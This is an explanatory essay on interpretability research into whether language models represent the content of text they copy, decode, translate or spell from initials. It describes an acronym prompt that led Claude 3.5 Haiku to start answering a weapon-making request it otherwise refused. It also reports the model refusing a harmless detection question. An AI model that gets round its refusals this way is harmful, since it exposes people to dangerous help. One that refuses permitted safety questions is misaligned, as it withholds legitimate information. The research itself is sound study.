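# Do Language Models Understand the Text They Produce by Copying, Decoding, Translating or Assembling?

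## What would it mean for a model to grasp what it writes?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write essays and software, but also for simpler tasks, such as repeating a paragraph, decoding a message or translating a letter into French. The simpler tasks are useful for studying how much a model grasps of its own text, because a person can do some of them without understanding the text at all. For example, a typist can copy a contract in a language she does not read. When a model copies the contract, the copy looks the same whether or not anything inside the model represents what the contract says, so researchers have to examine the model's computation to find out.

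### From tokens to text

Text goes into a model as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. An activation is the list at one layer for one token position. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries a particular piece of information, such as that the text is French or that a city is in Texas.

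Today's chatbots nearly all use one design, the transformer. Its layers do not replace the activation but add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of research on models' internals. After three layers the activation is

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the starting list for the token and each a and m is what one layer's two parts contribute. The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes weights over the positions so far and fetches a weighted mix of what it finds there. The m terms come from small networks that work on each position separately and often supply stored facts. In the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the last position starts out with little more than the word "is". Attention heads have to bring "capital" and "Dallas"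 to it before the model can continue with "Austin".

At the end, the model multiplies the last layer's activation by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary (51,200 tokens for Minerva). A selection procedure picks one token, usually a high-scoring one, and adds it to the text. Then the whole computation runs again on the longer text, so each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

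### Rules that leave meaning out

A mechanical transformation produces text from other text by a rule that one can state without mentioning meaning. The simplest case is copying, where the model writes the next token of the source. Taking initials is slightly harder because the model has to find the first letter of each word. Those letters may spell a word, but one can follow the rule without noticing it. Ciphers require a table or some counting. A shift cipher turns plaintext (the message in ordinary language) into ciphertext (its encoded form) by replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet.

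People disagree about whether translation belongs in this series. The English word "bank" translates to one French word in a sentence about loans and another in a sentence about rivers. A rule for choosing between them either mentions meaning or gives a very long list of the neighbouring words that go with each choice. Someone who thinks the list would be enough will call translation mechanical, unless they also think that such a list amounts to a description of meaning.

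The rule only determines what a task requires. A typist may understand every clause of the contract she copies, and a model may represent the content of a text that it could have copied without doing so. Still, there is reason to expect production and understanding to separate more often in models than in people, because people mostly have to understand a kind of text before they can write it well, whereas training pushes a model directly towards the right output. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes on this basis that a model's ability to generate does not depend on its ability to understand the same sort of output, and can exceed it.

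But the training objective doesn't determine how a model meets it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that prediction itself rewards something like concepts. Their example is a pattern that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found in one of its models. The pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. When researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that models understand everything they write. They think crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, so the question is which of them handles a given task. For copying, decoding and translating, that question is more useful than whether models understand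 text in general.

An older argument holds that no such finding could matter. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching the symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he passes back symbols that are, unknown to him, answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding. The systems reply grants that the man does not understand Chinese but holds that the man, rule book, scratch paper and symbols together do. Its defenders include Ned Block and Daniel Dennett, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, so that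 the whole system was inside him, and still not know what the story was about. Some reply that the man would then contain a second subsystem that does understand Chinese, but Searle says they are assuming what they need to prove.

Measurement will not settle whether a model understands what it writes, because Searle's argument applies to any formal program, whatever its inner workings. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether the system that produces the answers contains a state that tracks hamburgers, and whether the answers depend on that state.

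### Presence, use and report

Three tests address the narrower question of whether a model grasps the content of the text it writes. In the presence test, researchers try to read the content from the model's activations. In the use test, they change that content in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the report test, they ask the model questions about the content.

The first two tests closely resemble criteria from philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding's two criteria, that a pattern of activations bear information about something and that the system use this information to perform its task. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out a gap between the two, since information can be present in a format that later stages cannot readily use. For example, the signal that leaves the retina contains what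 a brain needs to identify an object, but the identity becomes easy to read off only after further processing.

The standard tool for testing whether information is present in a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information. A researcher might run a model on some passages about food and some about other things, record the activations, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer to show which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Middle layers may hold information in a format that the final matrix does not fit, so a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model has not represented it.

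Tests of use interfere with the model while it runs. Ablation removes a component or a pattern to see what the model needed it for. In patching, researchers save an activation from a run on one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding activation during a run on a second prompt. They usually measure the effect by subtracting an answer's score in the patched run from its score in the ordinary run.

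In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to patching on the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the patterns for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and switched on patterns for California that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the state, because the answer changed to California's capital rather than to just any wrong answer. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because models often have a second route to the same result. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that the model ignored the information.

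A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that early work largely assumed the model used what the probe found. The information may be left over from an earlier step and play no part in later ones. The probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Or the probe may be powerful enough to fit noise. One remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score on those from its score on the real ones. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, uses a stricter test. Its probe must recover the right answer, give the opposite answer when a minimal edit reverses the evidence, and beat sham and random directions, which must stay at chance. Even then, the paper claims only a gap between internal state and output,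 and does not address human-style understanding.

### Passing one test and failing another

The tests can disagree in more than one direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this clearly in image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions where the objects were, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of position flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count there, so a researcher using only probes would have picked the wrong layer as the one that affects the answer.

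In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave Minerva-7B questions containing a falsehood. A probe fitted on 640 other prompts could tell truth from falsehood at layer 10 with 77% accuracy. Erasing the direction the probe relied on restored none of the correct answers that the falsehood had displaced, while erasing the direction for the false word restored 11 of 25. Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe's information is inert. The contrast is suggestive, but it is not obvious why erasing a signal for truth should restore correct answers. A drop in accuracy would have been a more natural result to look for.

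A model's internal states can also contain content that never appears in its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three openly available models on about 1,700 factual questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each question from each model. In all three models, a probe on the internal states was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than scores based only on output probabilities. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The study tested stored facts rather than the content of a text in progress, and the usual caution about probes applies. But anyone who judged these models only by their answers would have underestimated what their activations contain.

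Arithmetic gives the clearest example of a model using something it doesn't report correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. It reported the sum correctly but misdescribed its procedure, so the example is more relevant to whether a model can describe its own processing than to whether it grasps the content of what it writes.

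Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a subtler case, in which a model read a passage where the next word should be an adjective. When the task was simply to predict the next word, the model chose an adjective, but the label "adjective" did not enter the J-space, the small part of the activations made of concepts the model is ready to put into words. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, the label appeared there while the model was still reading, and the model answered correctly. The part of speech guided the model's output both times but became ready to report only when the question required it, so the way an experimenter asks can change what is being tested.

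### Before, during or after the writing

The timing of the question also affects what a report test can show. Since a model reads its own output, it could write a message piece by piece without representing what the message says, then describe the content as well as any other reader. If the model answers correctly after writing the message, that shows it can read the message, but not whether the content played any part in the writing.

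There is good evidence that a model sometimes settles on content before it writes the words. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of that line. Interfering with them there changed the final word, while the same interference at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, planting a different word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found this planning in only about half of the poems they examined, and cannot say whether the model did not plan in the rest or their tools missed it.

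*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that information about later text may simply help the model with the current word. A probe that predicts later text is therefore not enough to show planning. A stronger case needs an effect on both the later target and the words that lead up to it. The couplet meets that standard, because suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

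### A worked example: URYYB

Suppose a user gives a model the string URYYB, explains that each letter is 13 places in the alphabet from the original, and asks for the message. U becomes H, R becomes E, each Y becomes L and B becomes O. The model writes HELLO.

What a model has to compute to write HELLO depends on how it writes the word. If it writes the word as a single token from its vocabulary, it has to choose the whole word in one pass. If it spells the word out letter by letter, each pass can deal with one letter, and no pass has to involve the word.

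To test for presence, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary text to tell greetings from apologies, then apply it unchanged to the activations on URYYB and on the first few letters of the answer. FBEEL is a good comparison because it decodes to SORRY and has the same pattern of repeated letters. The logit lens could show whether "hello" or a related word appears at some middle layer. If the probe works on plain greetings but stays at chance here until the model has written all of HELLO, that is evidence against grasp during decoding. It isn't decisive, because the model might hold the content in a form that the probe misses.

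One version of the use test is to ablate the greeting pattern while the model decodes. If the letters still come out right, the decoding probably did not need the pattern, although a backup route could produce the same result. The other version is to ask the model to reply to the message without writing it out, and to patch in activations from a run on FBEEL. A model that works from the content should stop returning the greeting and start accepting an apology. If it keeps returning the greeting, and the same patch is shown to change other behaviour, then any information about the message in the patched activations does not steer the reply.

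To test whether the model can report what the message means, the researcher asks whether it is a greeting or an apology and requires a one-word answer before the model writes any plaintext. If the model decoded the letters correctly on one run but answered this question at chance on another, it would fit the typist's pattern of transforming text without grasping it. Failing with HELLO already on the page would be worse, because the model would then only have to read an English word.

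HELLO works as an illustration but is a poor choice for a real experiment. Explanations of this cipher often use greetings as examples, so a model's training data may have included URYYB and HELLO side by side. The model could then pass the presence test by recalling the pair, without decoding anything.

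## Can a model spell a word without knowing which word it is spelling?

A model is less likely to be recalling the answer if the experimenter invents the puzzle. For example, the initials of "Cold Apples Taste Sweet" spell CATS, and the model is unlikely to have seen the phrase and the answer together in training.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues examined a puzzle of this kind in the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the Dallas and carrot examples. They gave the model a phrase whose initials spelled the name of a weapon, and told it to put the initials together, explain how to make the thing they named, and answer immediately without thinking step by step. Haiku refused when asked the same question using the weapon's ordinary name, but when given the phrase, it wrote the name and began to comply before refusing.

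When the researchers traced the computation behind the word, they found nothing that represented it until Haiku had written the word. This is evidence against the view that Haiku worked out the word first and failed only by not objecting to it.

### How to trace a single token

The tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to write a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The individual units in a model's small networks are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for these networks. It has far more units, called features, and the training keeps all but a few inactive at any moment. Many features have a function that a person can describe. One may respond to the word "digital", and another may raise the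 scores of tokens that start with D. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.

The best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So when the researchers study a particular prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, and these corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. Nobody can interpret an error node, but a large one suggests that the features missed something important. The researchers also hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the original model's run on the prompt.

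With these adjustments, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple multiplication. If feature s has activation aₛ, and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, the total input to t is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

For example, suppose a feature that responds to "Cold" has activation 3 and connects with weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes words starting with C. The first feature then adds 1.5 to the second's input. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

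The graph shows how the substitute reached the token, but the original model may have taken another route. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original. In an outside check of the method, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used it to trace how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compares numbers, a mechanism other researchers had already worked out. The results broadly support the method, with hints that it may divide up a computation differently from older techniques.

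Two limitations of the graph matter for the weapon puzzle. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows which information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. A graph also traces only what contributed to a token, so it can't explain why the model didn't produce another response, such as a refusal.

### Votes for letters

Haiku began its reply with the weapon's name as a single token, so it had to combine the letters in one pass. In the graph for that token, parallel paths ran from the words of the phrase to the output. Each path started from the features for one word, passed through features for extracting initials, and ended at features that promote tokens with a particular letter in a particular position. Lindsey and colleagues found no feature that combined several letters to represent the whole word. The paths met only in the output scores, where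 each raised the score of the same token.

The harmless phrase shows how votes for letters can pick out a word. Suppose that three paths are at work on "Cold Apples Taste Sweet", and that each adds 2 to the score of every candidate with the right letter in its position. (The numbers are invented.) One path favours C in first place, another favours A in second place and another favours T in third. CATS matches all three and scores 6. CARS has the C and the A but not the T, so it scores 4. BATS has the A and the T but not the C, and it also scores 4. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

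P(CATS) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴ + e⁴) ≈ 403.4 / 512.6 ≈ 0.79

CARS and BATS get about 0.11 each. The model will usually write CATS, although nothing in the arithmetic refers to cats, or even to the word "cats". The path for C would contribute the same if the phrase had spelled CORN.

The example has no path for the S because Haiku's graph also effectively lacked a path for one letter. Features for that letter were active but did not help the correct word. In the example, a candidate such as CATO would then match C, A and T as well as CATS does, and with both as candidates, each would get a probability of about 0.44. Haiku made similar mistakes. It almost always got the first three letters right, but in roughly 10% of cases it produced a garbled version with a wrong or extra letter towards the end. A model that had already selected a common four-letter word would probably not misspell it that often.

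The garbled spellings also raise a difficulty for the account. If one letter received no useful vote, something else must have made Haiku choose correctly about 90% of the time. Haiku may have favored the correct word because it is a common token and the garbled versions are not words. Or the graph may have missed part of the computation, possibly including a representation of the whole word. The researchers report that the letters were never combined, but the evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that no combination appeared among the features they could see.

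### Acronyms in simpler models

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) had already found, in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, that GPT-2 Small builds acronyms out of separate letters. The model has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The researchers gave it 800 invented names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", each followed by an opening bracket, and had it continue with the initials. The combinations were too odd for the model to have memorised the answers. They also chose acronyms that GPT-2 has to write as three separate tokens, so it produced each letter in a separate forward pass.

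To find the parts responsible, the researchers patched in activations from prompts with a word or a letter changed, and measured how much this reduced the correct letter's lead over the best wrong letter. Eight attention heads were enough for the task. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over the dataset, GPT-2 did slightly better than before. Four of the eight, which they named letter mover heads, contribute most to the prediction. From the position where the next letter is due, these heads attend to the capital letter of the corresponding word and copy it. The small networks within the layers were not relevant to the task.

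To copy the right capital, the heads have to find the right word. For the second and third letters, GPT-2 relies heavily on the letter it has just written. It has no previous letter to use for the first, so it relies on position. Tokens further along in the text generally attend less to its start, which gives later layers a rough measure of distance. The researchers swapped these attention values between the first and third words, along with the position signals that GPT-2 adds to each token before its first layer. The model's average prediction for the first letter then changed to the third word's initial. Swapping the attention values caused most of the shift in where the heads attended.

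GPT-2 can therefore write WVZ without having all three letters in one state. The acronym also has no meaning for the model to represent. This is copying with a rule for where to look next, and it closely fits the definition of a mechanical transformation. Haiku's task was harder because it had to use all the letters to produce a single token, and because the result was a word with a meaning.

Ameisen and colleagues traced an acronym that falls between these cases. They gave their 18-layer model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", an opening bracket and the letter N, and it completed the acronym with the single token DAG. As in Haiku, paths from the separate words promoted the separate letters. But this model also had features for combinations of letters, with one group promoting tokens beginning with DA and another promoting DAG itself. When the researchers suppressed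 the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", activity in the DA group fell, as expected if that group combines the two letters. The single-letter features also connected directly to the output, so the model used both separate letters and combinations to produce the token.

So a model can promote letters in parallel and still form a combined representation, and even a small model can form one. But a feature that promotes the token DAG may carry no information about what the token means. A model could have a state specific to the word it is about to write, which is one sense of knowing the word, and still have nothing active about weapons or animals. In the Haiku graph, the researchers found neither a state for the token nor one for its meaning before the word appeared.

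### After the word is on the page

Once Haiku had written the weapon's name, the puzzle was solved and the model only had to read a common word in its own reply, but it did not refuse at that point. Lindsey and colleagues found two features on the name's token that were plausibly connected with harmful requests or refusals. These features were only about 30% and 10% as active as when a user asked the question directly.

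The features specific to making this weapon were not active there either. They became active a few words later, after Haiku had restated the request in its own words, and reached roughly 80% of the strength they had on the direct question. The researchers' explanation is that the two halves of the request were in different places. The user's message asked how to make something, and the model's reply named it. Attention heads would have had to combine the two, and apparently did not until the reply itself contained both.

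To test this, the researchers switched on one of the missing features, which represents making the weapon, at the position of the weapon's name. They set it to ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could be made to refuse immediately. For comparison, they strengthened features that respond to the weapon's name in general. Across the range of strengths they tried, the probability of refusal rose from almost nothing to at most 6%, and refusal never became the most likely response.

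The comparison makes this the best evidence in the study. If any extra activity related to the weapon were enough to cause a refusal, the general features should have worked as well. The model seems to need the specific combination of the weapon and the request to make it. The result still calls for some caution because the intervention used ten times the later strength, well outside what the model produced by itself, and it caused a refusal only when the researchers let the attention weights change in response. Part of the mechanism therefore lies in attention, which the graphs don't show.

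The intervention shows what Haiku was missing after it had written the word, but doesn't directly test whether Haiku had combined the letters beforehand. The evidence that it hadn't comes from the graph and the garbled spellings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the model "unwittingly" spelled the word. This is a reasonable description of the graph, but it sounds more certain than the evidence for the spelling stage allows.

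A direct test would be to find a feature for the whole word and switch it on before Haiku starts writing. If Haiku then refused without writing the name, this would support the view that it had previously lacked a representation of the word at that stage. If it went on as before, the researchers would have to explain why activating the feature made no difference. What happened after Haiku wrote the name suggests that a general feature for the word might not be enough, and the model would also need to connect it with the request.

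### When the model gets the letters themselves

In a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey gave Haiku the letters of the weapon's name separated by spaces, so it no longer had to extract initials. They again told it to put the letters together and answer immediately, but this time Haiku refused at once. In the graph for the first token of the refusal, the letters combined into a representation of the word, which activated features for weapons and then for harmful requests.

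So the same model did assemble the word internally when it received the bare letters. The researchers had expected this refusal to work like the refusal of the direct question, but it did not. They found no features specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" contributed little to the graph. Replacing "make" with "detect" should therefore leave the refusal in place. It did, although someone who asks how to detect a weapon is asking about safety. The reply declined to give advice about creating weapons, which the user had not requested.

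Chen and Lindsey tried the detection question with the other two ways of naming the weapon as well. The responses were:

| How the prompt named the weapon | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | Refused | Answered |
| Letters with spaces between them | Refused | Refused |
| Initials of a phrase | Wrote the name, began to comply, then refused | Answered |

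The table shows why refusal is a poor measure of understanding. Haiku distinguished a dangerous question from a harmless one when the word was written normally, but when the letters were spaced out, it recognised the weapon without making that distinction. Further tests confirmed that Haiku was more likely to refuse when the letters were spaced out than when the user asked outright.

Chen and Lindsey could partly explain why the reply to the detection question referred to "creating" weapons. According to the graph, the model combined the weapon with a tendency to name a harmful act it would refuse to do. When they strongly suppressed the features that promote the weapon's name, the features behind "creating" fell to 1% of their original activity, and the refusal continued with an unrelated topic. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the reply went on to mention detection, which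 the user had asked about.

The researchers could not find the root cause of the refusal. The general weapon feature cannot explain it alone, because it was more active on the plainly worded detection question, which Haiku answered. When they traced the features for harmful requests further back, they mostly reached error nodes. One guess is that a word with its letters spaced out resembles disguised requests that Haiku had learned in training to refuse, but they saw no direct evidence for this. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

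There is firmer evidence that models rebuild words from bare letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three openly available models ordinary questions in which every character was a separate token and nothing marked where words ended. At each layer, they compared the activations with the word tokens in the model's vocabulary and counted a word as recovered if it ranked among the top five matches at any position. At the best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the words, Llama-3.2-3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5-7B a little over half.

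Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words from the activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started in the late ones, which suggests that the models use the rebuilt words mostly early on. Blocking attention among the letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. These results meet the presence and use tests for the identity of a word. But the recovery score is a poor guide to performance across models. Qwen recovered the smallest share of words, yet its accuracy fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points compared with normal text, while Llama's fell by more than 30.

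These results suggest why bare letters and initials led to such different outcomes in Haiku. Bare letters are adjacent, so early layers can join them into a word and the remaining layers can work with that word. In a phrase such as "Cold Apples Taste Sweet", the early layers receive four ordinary words, and little prompts them to combine the initials into "cats". The initials become relevant when the model is about to write the answer. In the 18-layer model, the features that promoted single letters and their combinations appeared only from layer 13 onwards, which leaves few layers in which a word could activate anything about its meaning.

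This is a conjecture, since it combines findings from different models, but it resembles a known failure with two-step factual questions. Lindsey and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that a model sometimes completes the first step too late, after the layers that could have carried out the second.

### How far the result reaches

The initials finding comes from a handful of prompts given to one small model, Haiku, released in October 2024. Even replacing one word of the phrase with another that had the same initial made Haiku much more likely to refuse just after restating the request. The researchers present their cases as proof that a mechanism can occur, and do not claim that it is typical. They selected cases where their method worked, which they estimate happens for about a quarter of the prompts they try. A larger survey would have been laborious, because Anthropic estimates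 that understanding the graph for even a short prompt takes a few hours.

The instruction to answer immediately also matters, because without it a model might first write out C, A, T, S and then read the letters back. That would make the initials puzzle much like the bare-letter puzzle, which Haiku solved internally. The result therefore applies most directly to models that must produce a word in one pass, and less to models that reason in writing before they answer. Even for those models, checking only the finished answer would not reveal whether the model had read the word back from written letters or produced it in one pass.

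Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the initials experiment on a stronger model, although researchers outside Anthropic could run it on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

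The closest later evidence comes from studies of whether models represent a word before they write it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that this ability grows with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models can also go from raw letters to what they stand for. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented a protein's function while reading its sequence. Both findings make it more likely that a stronger model would represent "cats" before writing CATS.

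The model might not use that representation, however. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for the position from which a planned word influences the text that follows. In every Qwen3 model tested (up to 32 billion parameters) and every Llama-3 model tested (up to 70 billion), the activations at a line break contained information that could be used to plan the next line, but the models still relied on the last word before the break. If initials work the same way, a probe could find "cats" inside a large model even though the separate signals for C, A, T and S determined what the model wrote.

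## Does a model read what it copies?

In the initials puzzle, Haiku had to write a word that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Copying a passage is easier, because every token is already in the prompt and the model only has to find the right one each time. Models can copy ordinary text with either of two mechanisms. One, known since 2021, works on any text, including nonsense. The other, which a group at Northeastern University described in 2025, copies whole words and appears to copy their meanings with them.

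### How an induction head copies

The older mechanism is the induction head, which relies on a second attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model is copying a passage that mentions a waxwing, a kind of bird. The model's vocabulary breaks the word into the tokens w, ax and wing, and the model has just written w.

When the model first read the passage, the earlier head copied some information from each token to the one after it, so the activation for ax records that the token before it was w. At the new w, the induction head attends to ax because this record matches the current token, and raises the score of ax. After the model writes ax, the same steps lead to wing.

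Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give a general rule for what an induction head does. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises B's score, whatever A and B are. They usually test for this by giving the model a string of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. The string has no meaning, so the model can't be using meaning to copy it.

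Engineers can even build this copying into a model explicitly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component for this to 1.7-billion-parameter models. The best versions repeated random strings almost perfectly at every length. In one test, the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

Meaning may still affect where a head copies from. In "the cat sat on the mat", both "cat" and "mat" follow "the", so the rule doesn't determine what to write after another "the". In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that the induction heads in one small model select among such candidates in different ways, depending on the context. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied heads that copy from far back in a text, and found that they select where to copy from using content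 that a match on the last few tokens would miss. These heads still copy only the token that came next.

### Heads that carry whole words

Copying one token at a time does not explain how a model translates. The French *pommes de terre* may take four tokens and the English "potatoes" two, so the tokens do not line up one to one. Olsson and colleagues noticed an attention head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random strings and also helped to translate between English, French and German. They suggested that one kind of head might do both jobs by matching similar things as well as identical ones.

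Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models mostly divide this work between two groups of heads. Token induction heads follow the rule above. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word, and copy the word as a unit. The researchers looked for both groups in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, four openly available models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

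To find concept heads, they tested whether a head carries information beyond the next token. Their example prompt contains random tokens and "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens, and "w". A corrupted version replaces everything before the line break, including "waxwing", so nothing in the prompt indicates that "ax" should follow "w".

The researchers took one head's output from the original run, at the last random token before the final w, and patched it into the corrupted run at the same place. The next token there is w, so a head that copies only the next token would bring nothing about ax. If the patch makes ax more likely once the model reaches w, the head was carrying more of the word. A head's concept copying score is the average increase:

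concept score = (1/|C|) Σ [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt with the head patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

Here C is a set of 1,024 names from a dataset of facts, and c₂ is the second token of each name, like ax in "waxwing". The token copying score replaces the names with a set R of random strings, and measures the first token of each, r₁:

token score = (1/|R|) Σ [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt with the head patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

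The increases are small. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, which was roughly ten times the runner-up's score. The scores are useful mainly for ranking heads, and removing many heads together provides stronger evidence.

A head could also get a high concept score by carrying the next two tokens of any string, whether or not they form a word. When Feucht and colleagues measured the second token of random strings, the largest effect in each model was at most a third as large as for names. This favours their interpretation, although the effect for random strings was not zero.

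The two rankings also have few heads in common near the top, and heads with high concept scores did not tend to have high token scores in any model. The two kinds of head tend to attend to different tokens, though some heads attend to both. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into window, p and ane, its token heads tend to attend to window and its concept heads to ane. Across the model's heads, the correlation between copying score and the expected attention was 0.63 for token heads and 0.44 for concept heads.

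### Removing one group of heads

If the two groups do different jobs, removing each should damage different tasks. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list that stopped just before the tenth entry. The second list might translate the first into English, give synonyms or antonyms, change the words to capitals, or simply repeat them. One version repeated meaningless strings of tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over ordinary documents. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

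| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nonsense | Fails | Survives |
| Repeat English words | Survives | Survives |
| Change English words to capitals | Survives | Survives |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Survives | Drops sharply |

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved much the same way, though the roles of the two groups of heads were less distinct. Llama-3-8b seemed to use both groups to change words to capitals, and removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense.

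Pythia-6.9b fits this pattern less well. Removing its concept heads hurt the meaning-based tasks most, as in the other models, but removing its token heads hurt those tasks too. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two roles may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. Results from one model aren't enough to confirm this, but researchers could test it on other training checkpoints.

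### Keeping the sense and losing the words

The researchers also gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and let it begin a third copy. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly. With 32 of its 1,024 heads removed, all of them token heads, the model wrote a recognisable paraphrase. It left out "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times", and moved "a kind of opalescent light" to the end. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line program as a single equivalent line.

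These are the most striking results in the study, but they are examples, with no count of how often the meaning was preserved, and some of the other paraphrases are poor. In the original sentence, the narrator rereads his own comments on a poet's lines. In OLMo-2-7b's paraphrase, he rereads the lines themselves. Pythia's paraphrase adds that he found his comments true and agreed with them. Llama-3-8b was also the only model whose rewritten program was equivalent to the original.

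Copying a sentence without token heads is harder than the list task in the table, where Llama-2-7b could still repeat English words. The list task scored only the first token of the tenth word, after nine finished examples. In the sentence task, the model had to choose every word, and at each point several wordings would have kept the meaning. The concept route can supply the right word when the prompt narrows the choice as much as the list does, but it doesn't reliably preserve exact wording over a whole sentence.

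A correct copy of an ordinary word does not show which route produced it, because either is enough. A long, exact copy suggests that token heads contributed, since the wording drifts without them. But it does not show whether concept heads were also carrying the content, which is what we need to know to tell whether the model read the passage. Mistakes may be more informative. A model that writes "times" for "cases" has probably kept some of the meaning, whereas a garbled spelling would suggest that it used the token route.

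### A word or its meaning?

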